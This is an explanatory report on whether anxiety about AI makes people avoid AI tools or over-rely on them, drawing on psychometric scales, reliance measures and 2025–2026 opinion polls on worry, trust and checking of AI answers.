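# Whether anxiety about AI leads people to avoid it or to over-trust it

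## What anxiety, trust, reliance and checking mean, and how they are measured

AI anxiety is unease or fear about having to learn AI, being replaced by it, or living in a society that has lost control of it. Psychologists measure it mostly by questionnaire. Separately, researchers who study how people work with computers examine how people use AI advice, including when they refuse good help or accept false answers. How anxiety affects this behaviour is an open question. The more expected effect is that anxious people avoid AI, but they may also rely on it more because they doubt their own judgment or see no point in checking a machine they do not understand.

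The same person can avoid AI in one setting and rely on it too much in another. Suppose an office worker who dreads AI has never opened a chatbot at home and doesn't intend to. At work, her employer has built one into the email program, her manager wants replies within the hour, and she sends its drafts unread. If asked, she would sincerely say she doesn't trust AI, although at work she behaves as if she trusted it completely. Her anxiety, her trust in the software and her behavior are different things, and researchers measure them in different ways.

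### Kinds of anxiety, and what people fear

State anxiety is how anxious a person is now, while trait anxiety is how readily they become anxious in general. An office worker who is usually calm may still tense up whenever an AI chat window opens. Psychologists call anxiety incidental when its cause is unrelated to the decision at hand, as when someone watches a frightening film before an estimation task.

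AI anxiety is anxiety about AI itself, which limits what experiments with frightening films can show about it. People scared by a film have learned nothing about the adviser, whereas people who fear AI usually also hold beliefs about it, for instance that it makes mistakes or is cleverer than they are. Those beliefs could change their behaviour independently of the fear.

Different fears about AI can lead people to act differently. Someone who fears wrong answers has a reason to check them or to avoid the system. Someone who fears losing her job to AI may use it as much as she can to avoid falling behind. Fear of looking incompetent could lead a person to rely on a polished AI draft, or to avoid using the tool where colleagues can see her struggle. Fear that society will lose control of AI has little bearing on whether to let it write an email.

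Many studies measure AI anxiety with the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang published in 2019. People rate 21 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and the ratings add up to a total between 21 and 147. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* reports that the scale has four dimensions. Eight statements concern learning and using AI, six concern job replacement, four concern perceived risks to society ("sociotechnical blindness"), and three concern humanlike machines ("AI configuration"). Sample statements are "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" for learning and "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary" for configuration.

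The scale is reliable in the technical sense that people's answers to its statements rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as answers become more consistent in this way, was very high in Wang and Wang's original study, at 0.964 for the whole scale and between 0.917 and 0.974 for its dimensions. But two people with the same total can still fear different things. Someone who rates all eight learning statements 6 and everything else 2 scores 74, and has a motive to stay away from AI. Someone who rates the job statements 6, the societal ones 4, and the learning and humanlike ones 2 also scores 74, but has a motive to get good at AI quickly.

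None of the four dimensions in Wang and Wang's scale covers the fear that a particular answer is wrong, which is the fear most likely to matter for checking. Alshaibani, Al-Rahmi and Tawafak (2025), in *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, built a different questionnaire with the same name after asking researchers at a Saudi university what worried them about using AI in their papers. Its four dimensions are inaccurate output, plagiarism, missing institutional guidelines and the loss of research skills, none of which overlaps with Wang and Wang's. Wang and Wang's scale also omits the fear of looking incompetent, and *The Age of Human Comparison With AI* (2026) introduces a separate scale for anxiety about how one's own competence compares with AI's. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory* identifies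 eight factors of AI anxiety from 494 questionnaires.

Even the original labels have changed meaning. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, uses "AI configuration" to mean worry about systems that fail or malfunction. It has four statements for this where the original has three, and its ratings run from 1 to 5. Two studies can therefore both report "AI anxiety" measured on the AIAS and mean rather different things.

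Wang and Wang, as Alshaibani and colleagues quote them, define AI anxiety as a fear that "inhibits an individual from interacting with AI". This definition makes avoidance part of anxiety, so it almost rules out an anxious person who uses AI all day. In this report, AI anxiety means only the unease, so that its effect on behaviour remains an open question.

### Trust, reliance and three steps of behaviour

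Trust is an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system's errors, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice, with or without trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but follows the advice because it seems the best option available, or who trusts the adviser in general but rejects one recommendation as mistaken. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add the wish to reduce one's workload, which might lead a busy office worker to send AI-drafted emails without trusting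 the system.

It helps to divide what she does into three steps.

1. **Using.** She uses the system or she does not. Not using it, at all or for a given task, is avoidance.
2. **Checking.** Having got an answer, she compares it with another source or with her own work, or she does not. This comparison is verification.
3. **Accepting.** She acts on the answer or rejects it. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

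Delegation means letting the AI system make the decision or carry out the task itself, which can leave the user no chance to check its output or decide whether to accept it. Algorithm aversion is the preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well. People can show it by not using a system or by rejecting its advice.

Anxiety could have opposite effects at different steps. A study of only one step will miss this, and may also give misleading results about that step. In most laboratory experiments on advice, participants cannot decline to see the AI's answer, so the results include people who would never have chosen to open the program. Surveys of users have the reverse problem. Alshaibani and colleagues excluded anyone with no experience of AI tools, which is sensible for a questionnaire about using them but removes the people who were anxious enough to stay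 away. If those people are also the most cautious, the anxious users who remain will look more trusting than anxious people in general.

Checking is the hardest step to observe, because a person who checks a correct answer accepts it, and so does a person who never looked. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a perfect checker and someone who checks nothing will differ in only five cases. Researchers therefore have to record the checking itself, for example whether a person opened the source. They also have to be careful about what counts as checking. Reading an AI's explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for looking at the evidence, and this report counts only looking at the evidence as verification. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who more often used the AI's explanation in reaching a decision also reported relying on the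 AI more, though the correlation was small (0.26). People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less.

In the same study, the correlation between how far people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425. Differences in the self-ratings therefore account for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared), which makes them a weak guide to what people do. Trust ratings can also miss changes in behaviour. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, adding explanations to the AI's advice barely changed average trust (4.45 without and 4.40 with, on a seven-point scale), but people's readiness to take up correct advice rose from about 30 to 39 percent.

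A better trust questionnaire would not solve this problem. A single score would still combine whether the office worker avoids AI at home, whether she checks its drafts at work and whether she accepts what they contain. It would also not measure whether the drafts were any good. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise the related problem that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

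### Measuring how people take advice

When the task is to estimate a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose someone first guesses 100, the AI advises 200, and she settles on 150. She has moved 50 of the 100 between her first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give 2 for this example.) The formula uses absolute values, so someone who moves away from the advice, from 100 to 50, also scores 0.5. A careful analyst will therefore also check which way people moved. If the advice equals the first guess, the denominator is zero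 and the measure is undefined.

The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether moving toward the advice made the estimate more accurate. If the true number was 110, the woman who went from 100 to 150 increased her error from 10 to 40.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of measures that do take correctness into account. A person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. Cases in which the AI merely confirms the first decision drop out, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. Two kinds of disagreement matter:

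- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was at first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was at first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept to the right answer.

Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance, so appropriate reliance requires both to be high. Someone who never changes her mind scores 0 percent on relative AI reliance and 100 percent on relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI's advice gets the reverse.

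An example adapted from Schoeffer and colleagues shows why one number is not enough. Anna and Ben each answer ten yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on seven and wrong on three. To make both measures easy to calculate, suppose that the AI contradicts their first answers every time. Anna and Ben each follow its advice on seven questions.

| | Right advice followed (of 7) | Wrong advice followed (of 3) | Final answers correct (of 10) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
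|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 6 | 71% | 33% |

Anna and Ben agreed with the AI equally often. But Ben followed 71 percent of its right advice and 67 percent of its wrong advice, so he could not tell the two apart. He would have done better to accept all of it, which would have given him seven correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that when an AI is right more than half the time, people who cannot discern its errors will, on average, do no better than the AI alone, however often they overrule it.

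The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues can be read in the same way. They had 200 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the prediction. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

Without the highlighted words, participants switched to the AI's answer in 29.6 percent of disagreements when it was right (relative AI reliance) and 28.1 percent when it was wrong, which suggests they were mostly just keeping their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9 percent of cases in which participants rejected wrong advice (relative self-reliance) as a sign that they could recognise it. With the highlighted words, participants switched in 38.9 percent of disagreements when the AI was right and 30.6 percent when it was wrong. That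 does look like some discernment, although the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached statistical significance.

Other experiments show how easily following AI advice more often can be mistaken for judging it better. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent) than without (40.0 percent), and the effect on following was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. When an AI is usually right, following it more often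 will improve people's scores. Anxiety that made people more compliant could therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how often the AI in the test was right.

These measures are hard to apply to the office worker because they require a first decision, and she never writes a draft of her own. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions also lack this step, and that people may cling to an answer if an experimenter makes them commit to it. The measures also require a right answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, and an email has no right answer of that kind. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly begun to adapt the measures to generative AI, whose output often has no fixed standard of correctness. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used lay participants or online crowd workers, who lose little by being wrong.

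### What would show that anxiety is the cause

To show that anxiety causes avoidance or over-reliance, a researcher has to change how anxious people are while changing as little else as possible. She would randomly assign people to material that raises anxiety or to neutral material, and confirm that anxiety rose in the first group. Both groups would then do the same tasks with the option of using the same AI, which would give right and wrong answers in proportions she had set. If the anxious group chose not to use the AI more often, anxiety caused avoidance. If it followed wrong advice more often, anxiety caused over-reliance, and relative AI reliance would help identify which kind. If relative AI reliance rose while relative self-reliance fell, anxiety would have made people more compliant. If both fell, it would have made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

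Incidental anxiety is fairly easy to study this way. AI anxiety is harder, because most things that make people afraid of AI also tell them something about it. A news story about a chatbot's blunders raises fear, but it is also evidence that chatbots blunder, so a reader who then uses them less may be responding to the evidence rather than the fear. A story about layoffs has the opposite problem, because it suggests that AI works well. *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* examines the preliminary question of whether exposure to narratives about AI can raise anxiety about job replacement. Researchers cannot assign trait anxiety at random, so the best available evidence comes from following people over time to see whether those who were more anxious at the start later change their behaviour more. This establishes which came first but doesn't rule out that something else caused both.

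Much of the research on AI anxiety correlates scores from several questionnaires that people fill in at one sitting. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 students at a Chinese university and found a substantial correlation, 0.528, between Wang and Wang's anxiety scale and a scale of AI dependence. Wu and colleagues conclude that dependence is a maladaptive way of coping with anxiety, and that anxiety increases dependence partly by wearing down students' confidence in their ability to use AI.

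The data fit other explanations equally well. Students may become anxious about AI because they notice that they can no longer write an essay without it. Or students who are struggling with their courses may be both more anxious and more dependent on AI. The statistical analysis of confidence as a middle step does not show which explanation is right, because students answered all the questions at the same time and the researchers assumed the order of the steps.

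The questionnaires also overlap in content. One statement on the anxiety scale is "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may make us dependent", and one on the dependence scale is "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI". The confidence scale includes feeling "very relaxed" when interacting with AI, which is close to the absence of anxiety. Some of the correlation may come from asking people similar things twice.

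It is also unclear how much the dependence score reflects behaviour. Wu and colleagues detected no relation between the score and how often students said they used AI each week, after accounting for anxiety and background, and 44 of the 400 students said they used AI rarely or never. The students rated statements about their habits, and the study did not test how they responded to a wrong AI answer.

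## Polls: many people who worry about AI use it anyway

Most Americans worry about AI, and most have used it. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a national survey from December 2025 in which 70 percent of Americans were concerned about the growing use of AI and 77 percent said they used it. Even if the remaining 30 percent all used AI, at least 47 percent of Americans must have been both concerned about it and using it. The survey also found that 49 percent used AI at least once a week, so at least 19 percent of Americans were concerned about it and used it that often.

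Worry therefore doesn't keep most people away from AI altogether. It may still lead them to use AI less than they otherwise would, which a poll taken at one moment cannot show.

### Worry among frequent users

Gallup ran the broadest poll of 2026 on the subject, for Microsoft. Between April and July, it interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, and it plans to extend the study to 140. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighs concern across the 37 countries, but that people in Western countries express a lot of worry.

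The wording of a poll question affects who counts as worried about AI. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes a draft question that asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Gallup tested it in interviews with 48 people in four countries, and many refused to choose. One woman in India said she was 70 percent hopeful and 30 percent worried. The final questionnaire instead has a separate yes-or-no question for each feeling, so a person can report being both happy and worried, and someone slightly uneasy counts the same as someone terrified.

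The French technology site Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that, on that measure, 74 percent of Americans felt worried about AI, as did 68 percent of those who used it daily. Pew found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day. If the share in Gallup's poll was similar, about 76 percent of everyone else was worried, slightly more than among daily users. In Canada, too, more than half of daily users had fears about AI.

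Begeek reports that only 45 percent of Americans who use AI daily had a high level of trust in its results. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), a Gallup scientist says that frequent use is strongly associated with more trust and less worry across the study, but that Gallup doesn't know which causes which. Using AI may reassure people, or people who were never very worried may be more likely to start using it.

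Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on Pew's own survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. It includes a chapter on age, McClain's *How Americans' opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). Young adults were the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on themselves over the next 20 years. According to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), 48 percent of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on society, compared with 39 percent of those aged 30 to 49 and 37 percent of those 50 and older. The shares expecting a negative effect on themselves were 37, 30 and 28 percent. Yet adults under 50 were more likely than older people to use chatbots.

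*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll of 1,505 US adults, conducted from 14 to 18 May 2026. Of these, 1,163 used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sixty-five percent of all adults had used one in the past week. Sixty-four percent chose the statement that AI will undermine "our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by replacing people in most tasks over an opposing statement. At least 29 percent of adults must therefore have both chosen that statement and used a language model in the past week.

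Many users in the Elon poll were also uneasy about using the models. Fifty-one percent said they felt lazy or felt they were taking shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39 percent said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. As with the Chinese students, relying on AI could as easily have caused the unease as resulted from it. Younger users were also more involved with AI. Thirty-six percent of users under 30 had built their own AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for them, compared with 20 percent of users overall.

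Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of US workers told Gallup in September they worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. In a Gallup workforce survey from February, reported in LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement*, 18 percent thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, and three in ten employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures don't show whether the workers who feared for their jobs were the ones using AI.

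### How the wording changes the result

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited samples. Two of them appear below beside the questions from Gallup's 37-country study and the Elon poll.

| What the poll asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI makes them feel worried, yes or no (Gallup, April to July) | US adults | 74% worried |
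| Whether AI will do more harm or more good (Quinnipiac, 19–23 March) | 1,397 US adults, by telephone | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Whether they are more concerned or more excited, with a middle option (Pew, 22–28 June) | 3,488 US adults | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in the middle |
| How often they feel anxious when they think about AI (Elon, 14–18 May) | 1,163 US users of language models | 13% always or very often |

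The share of people with a positive view of AI is 34 percent in one survey and 9 percent in another, partly because many people choose a middle option when a poll offers one. Roser notes that a Gallup survey for Bentley University (3,270 adults, 4 to 11 May) also offered a middle option and also found only 9 percent positive. All five surveys in his comparison found more Americans negative than positive, so it is fairly certain that negative views are more common, but not by how much.

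The share of AI users who count as worried depends heavily on whether a poll asks if they worry or how often. By Gallup's yes-or-no question, two thirds of American daily users are worried. When the Elon poll asked users how often they feel anxious, relatively few reported frequent anxiety, while 45 percent said they felt curious always or very often. Both results can be true, because most worried users may think about their worry only when a pollster raises it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness worldwide, often in the same people.

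Estimates of use also vary. Pew found in February that 49 percent of US adults had ever used a chatbot, while the Elon poll found in May that 65 percent had used a language model in the past week. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain the difference. The polls drew different samples and asked different questions, and respondents may disagree on whether reading the AI summary at the top of a search page counts as use.

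### Why group figures say little about individuals

It is tempting to read the Pew results as evidence that worried people use AI more, since the young are both the most negative and among the heavier users. The inference doesn't hold. Suppose that 100 younger and 100 older people have the shares of negative views that Pew found, 48 and 37 percent, and that they use AI as follows. (The figures for use are invented.)

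| | Negative about AI: weekly users | Not negative: weekly users | All weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 younger people | 30 of 48 (63%) | 45 of 52 (87%) | 75 |
| 100 older people | 8 of 37 (22%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 35 |

The younger group is more negative about AI and uses it more, perhaps because young people are more comfortable with software and have more of their working lives at stake. But within each age group, people with negative views use AI less. The difference between the age groups hides this pattern. Pew's published percentages would look the same if people with negative views used AI more within each group.

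Comparisons between countries have the same weakness, and here the real figures pull in different directions. Gault reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Yet Singapore, which is also wealthy and had the largest share of daily users in the study at 46 percent, was among the most optimistic. More than 80 percent of Singaporeans who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. (Gault also gives 43 percent as the median share of daily users across the 37 countries, which looks too high if the leading country had 46 and Canada 29.)

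Countries also differ in how much people worry in general. Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in only three of the 37 countries: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Gallup scientist suggested to Gault that people under a lot of stress may express some of it in their answers about AI, though the data can't show how much. If so, a national figure for worry about AI partly measures general anxiety, which may affect behaviour differently from worry about AI.

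Trends over time are also group figures. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who had used chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent between 2024 and early 2026, while opinion of AI worsened. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also describes falling trust and growing use. Gallup found in its survey for Bentley University that attitudes had cooled most among young adults. Worry didn't stop the growth in use, but the new users could have come mostly from people who weren't worried.

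### Worry about society and worry about the answer

A person can believe that AI will wreck the job market and still trust it to give the correct boiling point of alcohol. Polls on worry mostly measure beliefs about AI's effects on society, but whether people check an answer depends on how accurate they think AI is.

People also expect AI to be worse for others than for themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40 percent of Americans expected a negative effect on society and 31 percent a negative effect on themselves. In the 37-country study, majorities of people who knew of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, but to benefit their country in only 18 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). One of Gallup's British interviewees was "not so worried for myself" but worried about jobs for people early in their careers.

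The gap is widest for critical thinking, the skill most relevant to checking AI's answers. In the Elon poll, 55 percent of adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information. But 42 percent of users said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and only 8 percent said it had made it worse. People who see over-reliance as other people's problem have little reason to check more carefully, however worried they are. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, also reported by ABC News, 56 percent of people who used chatbots for health advice at least monthly were likewise confident that they could tell true information from false.

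Trust in AI's answers can be high where worry about its effects on society is also high. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan. The polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people per country online between 14 August and 28 September 2026, using quotas to match the population, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a summary on a researcher's website. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), by one of the survey's three researchers, reports that 75 percent of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76 percent of those who used it for advice and 72 percent of those who used it for news.

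These percentages cover only users, so they probably overstate trust among the general population. When asked why they use AI, 64 percent chose faster and easier answers, and only 21 percent said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. If most people use AI for speed, then checking its answers takes up some of the time they wanted to save, whether or not they are anxious.

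### Use that people did not choose

Pollsters who measure AI use generally don't ask whether people had a choice. Gault reports that Gallup counts employed people as daily users if they use AI every day for either work or personal reasons. The office worker who uses AI only because of her job would therefore be a daily user. If she also said she was worried, she would be among the 68 percent, and her worry would appear to make no difference to her behaviour, even though she avoids AI wherever she can.

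The Elon poll suggests that being required to use AI at work is unlikely to explain most of the overlap between worry and use. Most users of nearly every chatbot said they used it mainly for personal purposes. Among ChatGPT users, 55 percent used it strictly for personal purposes and 6 percent only for business. Microsoft's Copilot was an exception, but Microsoft sells it with its office software, so many of its users probably have it because an employer bought it. Required use could still explain a good deal of the overlap in workforce surveys.

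Some workers do avoid AI. About half of US employees used it once a year or never, according to Gallup's workforce survey. Daily Sabah reports that 46 percent of workers who had AI tools but didn't use them said they preferred to keep working as they do now. About four in ten said they were ethically opposed to AI, and similar shares were concerned about data privacy or didn't believe AI could help them. None of these answers is an explicit statement of fear, but an anxious person might also say they prefer their current way of working.

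Outside work, people now encounter AI without seeking it out. In the Reuters Institute survey, 57 percent of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week. Someone who avoids chatbots out of nervousness may still read several AI answers a day. Delegating tasks to AI is still more of a choice, and it is less common. In the same survey, 67 percent had not used an AI agent in the past week, and only 14 percent had used one for a real task.

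### What people say about checking

In the Elon poll, 66 percent of users said they cross-checked AI answers against other kinds of sources, and 46 percent said they compared answers from several models. Seventy-three percent said they followed AI recommendations at least sometimes. These figures don't measure how often people check, so the 66 percent may include both people who check every claim and people who rarely check.

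Questions about a specific act produce lower numbers. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33 percent of people who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37 percent sometimes, and 28 percent rarely or never. Many said they verified answers about health or politics. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a British study by Ipsos in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. Clicks don't always mean verification, since people also open sources to read more about the subject.

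The 2025 Reuters Institute survey comes closest to showing who checks AI answers, although it compares people by trust and not by worry. According to PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage*, 46 percent of those who trusted AI answers in search clicked through to the sources, compared with 20 percent of those who distrusted them. If distrust made people check, one would expect the opposite. PPC Land takes the result to mean that people follow the links for more information and not to test the answer. People who distrust AI answers may also avoid them by going straight to the ordinary search results below, which would leave them with nothing to check.

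How well people understand AI may affect their use and trust of it separately from how they feel about it. The 2026 Reuters Institute survey also tested people's understanding of AI. Those who understood it better used and trusted it slightly less, after the researchers accounted for how aware of AI they were. The fg-zettelkasten summary attributes this to knowledge of AI's limitations, which both calm and worried people can have.

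No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a comparison of how often worried and unworried people check AI answers. In the Elon poll, 1,163 users answered questions about both anxiety and cross-checking. Thirteen percent were often anxious and 34 percent didn't cross-check, so it is possible that all of the often-anxious users checked or that none did. Elon University could settle this for its own sample by tabulating the two answers together, but with only about 150 often-anxious users, the estimate of how many of them check would have a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points.

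## How anxiety about AI affects how much people use it

National polls show that many people worry about AI and use it anyway. They rarely show whether more anxious people use it less, because that requires measuring both anxiety and use in each person. Psychologists have done this in many studies, mostly of students and health workers, with conflicting results. In some studies, more anxious people use AI less or intend to use it less. Others show no clear relation, and in a few, more anxious people are more enthusiastic users. The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different fears.

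### Evidence that anxiety reduces use

The clearest evidence of avoidance comes from health care. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2024) combines the results of 17 studies of health workers' willingness to use AI software that suggests diagnoses or treatments. More anxious workers tended to have less intention of using the software, with an average correlation of −0.41. Trust had the strongest correlation with intention of any factor analyzed, at 0.73.

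Anxiety therefore accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in workers' intention to use the software, and trust for about 53 percent. If the scores follow a bell curve, 37 percent of the more anxious half of workers would have an above-average intention to use it, compared with 63 percent of the less anxious half. For trust, the figures would be 76 percent of the more trusting half and 24 percent of the less trusting half.

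Some of the −0.41 probably comes from the wording of the questionnaires. One statement used to measure anxiety was "I feel apprehensive about using the system", which overlaps with the question of whether a doctor intends to use it. The figure may also be based on few studies, since the researchers required only three independent samples to include a factor. Few hospitals had installed such software, so most of the workers were predicting their own behaviour.

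The main meta-analyses since then do not update the figure for anxiety. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) draws on 119 studies, but its headline results concern usefulness, ease of use, social influence and attitudes. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combines 40 studies and finds that trust and attitudes predict intention to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* covers only five studies and finds that health workers are moderately anxious, but it does not relate this anxiety to their use of AI. The largest, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), covers more than 119,000 people and finds a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI in place of a human. If anxiety was part of that reluctance, its effect on intention may have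 shrunk as well.

Intention to use AI only partly predicts use. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* reports an average coefficient of 0.52 for the link between them. If anxiety reduced use only by reducing intention, a correlation of −0.41 with intention would become roughly −0.21 with use (−0.41 × 0.52). A study of nursing students, *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, found −0.19. The match is partly luck, since the two figures come from different groups of people and the link between intention and use varies a lot between studies. A correlation of −0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in use. Anxiety can also affect behaviour without affecting intention, as it did for the high-school students in Zhang and An's *Predictors of High School Students’ Intentions and Behaviors* (2026).

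The nursing study also shows that the link between anxiety and AI use could run in either direction. Its researchers treated not using AI as a possible cause of anxiety. Students who did not use AI scored about four points higher on an anxiety scale running from 21 to 105, after the researchers adjusted for attitudes, age, gender and year of study. Fear may keep students away from AI, or students who have never tried it may have had no chance to get over their fear.

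Anxious people may avoid AI because of their beliefs about it rather than their fear. In *Nurses’ AI training acceptance and tool usage*, more anxious nurses were less willing to be trained in AI and used AI tools less. Once the researchers adjusted for age, years of work and negative beliefs about AI, the link with anxiety was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps thinking poorly of AI makes some nurses both anxious about it and unwilling to use it. But if anxiety caused the negative beliefs, adjusting for them removes part of its real effect. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees* assumes that anxiety comes first. In its statistical model, anxiety lowers trainees' intention to use AI through perceived risk and attitudes, with an indirect effect of −0.20.

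Experiments could separate the two explanations, but so far they have tended to change beliefs and fear together. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports three survey experiments in which Chinese internet users considered scenarios about the risks of generative AI. All three scenarios lowered acceptance, and the one about losing personal property lowered it most.

### Knowledge, trust and anxiety

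Anxiety may also weaken the link between how much people think they know about AI and how much they trust it. Hu (2026), in *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students*, surveyed 450 students in mainland China who had used ChatGPT, which they could reach only through a virtual private network or a relay service. Among students with low anxiety (one standard deviation below average), each additional standard deviation of self-rated AI knowledge was associated with 0.76 standard deviations more trust in ChatGPT. The figure was 0.50 at average anxiety and 0.25 at high anxiety.

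The table below shows how far each kind of student's trust would be from average, in standard deviations, calculated from Hu's coefficients. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Low anxiety | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.53 | −0.47 |
| High | +0.97 | +0.03 |

Anxiety made almost no difference to trust among students who thought they knew little about AI. Among those who thought they knew a lot, the calm students trusted ChatGPT far more than average, while the anxious ones trusted it about as much as the average student.

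Hu suggests giving anxious students supervised, low-stakes practice so that their knowledge can turn into trust. But the anxious students may not have a problem, since someone who knows how ChatGPT works has reasons to doubt it as well as to trust it. The calm, confident students may be trusting it too much. Hu's questionnaire also measured how much students thought they knew, with statements such as "I can assess the trustworthiness of the information ChatGPT provides". The Reuters Institute tested understanding instead, and found that people who understood more tended to have slightly less trust.

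Hu's anxious students had lower trust, but their anxiety had no clear link to how much they used ChatGPT. The correlation between anxiety and continued use, which combined current use with the intention to carry on, was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The survey left out everyone who had never used ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it whether anxiety had kept other students from starting.

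Two other Chinese studies found that anxiety weakens a link of this kind. *Trusting and staying with AI doctors* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 233 users of medical chatbots, two thirds of them students. People who used the chatbots more trusted their competence more, but this link was weaker among those who were anxious about technology (the coefficient for the weakening was −0.131). Anxiety did not noticeably weaken the link between use and emotional attachment to the chatbot. *Generative AI acceptance and professional autonomy development* studied university physical education teachers. Those with a favourable view of generative AI were more innovative in their teaching, but this link was weaker among anxious teachers (coefficient −0.240).

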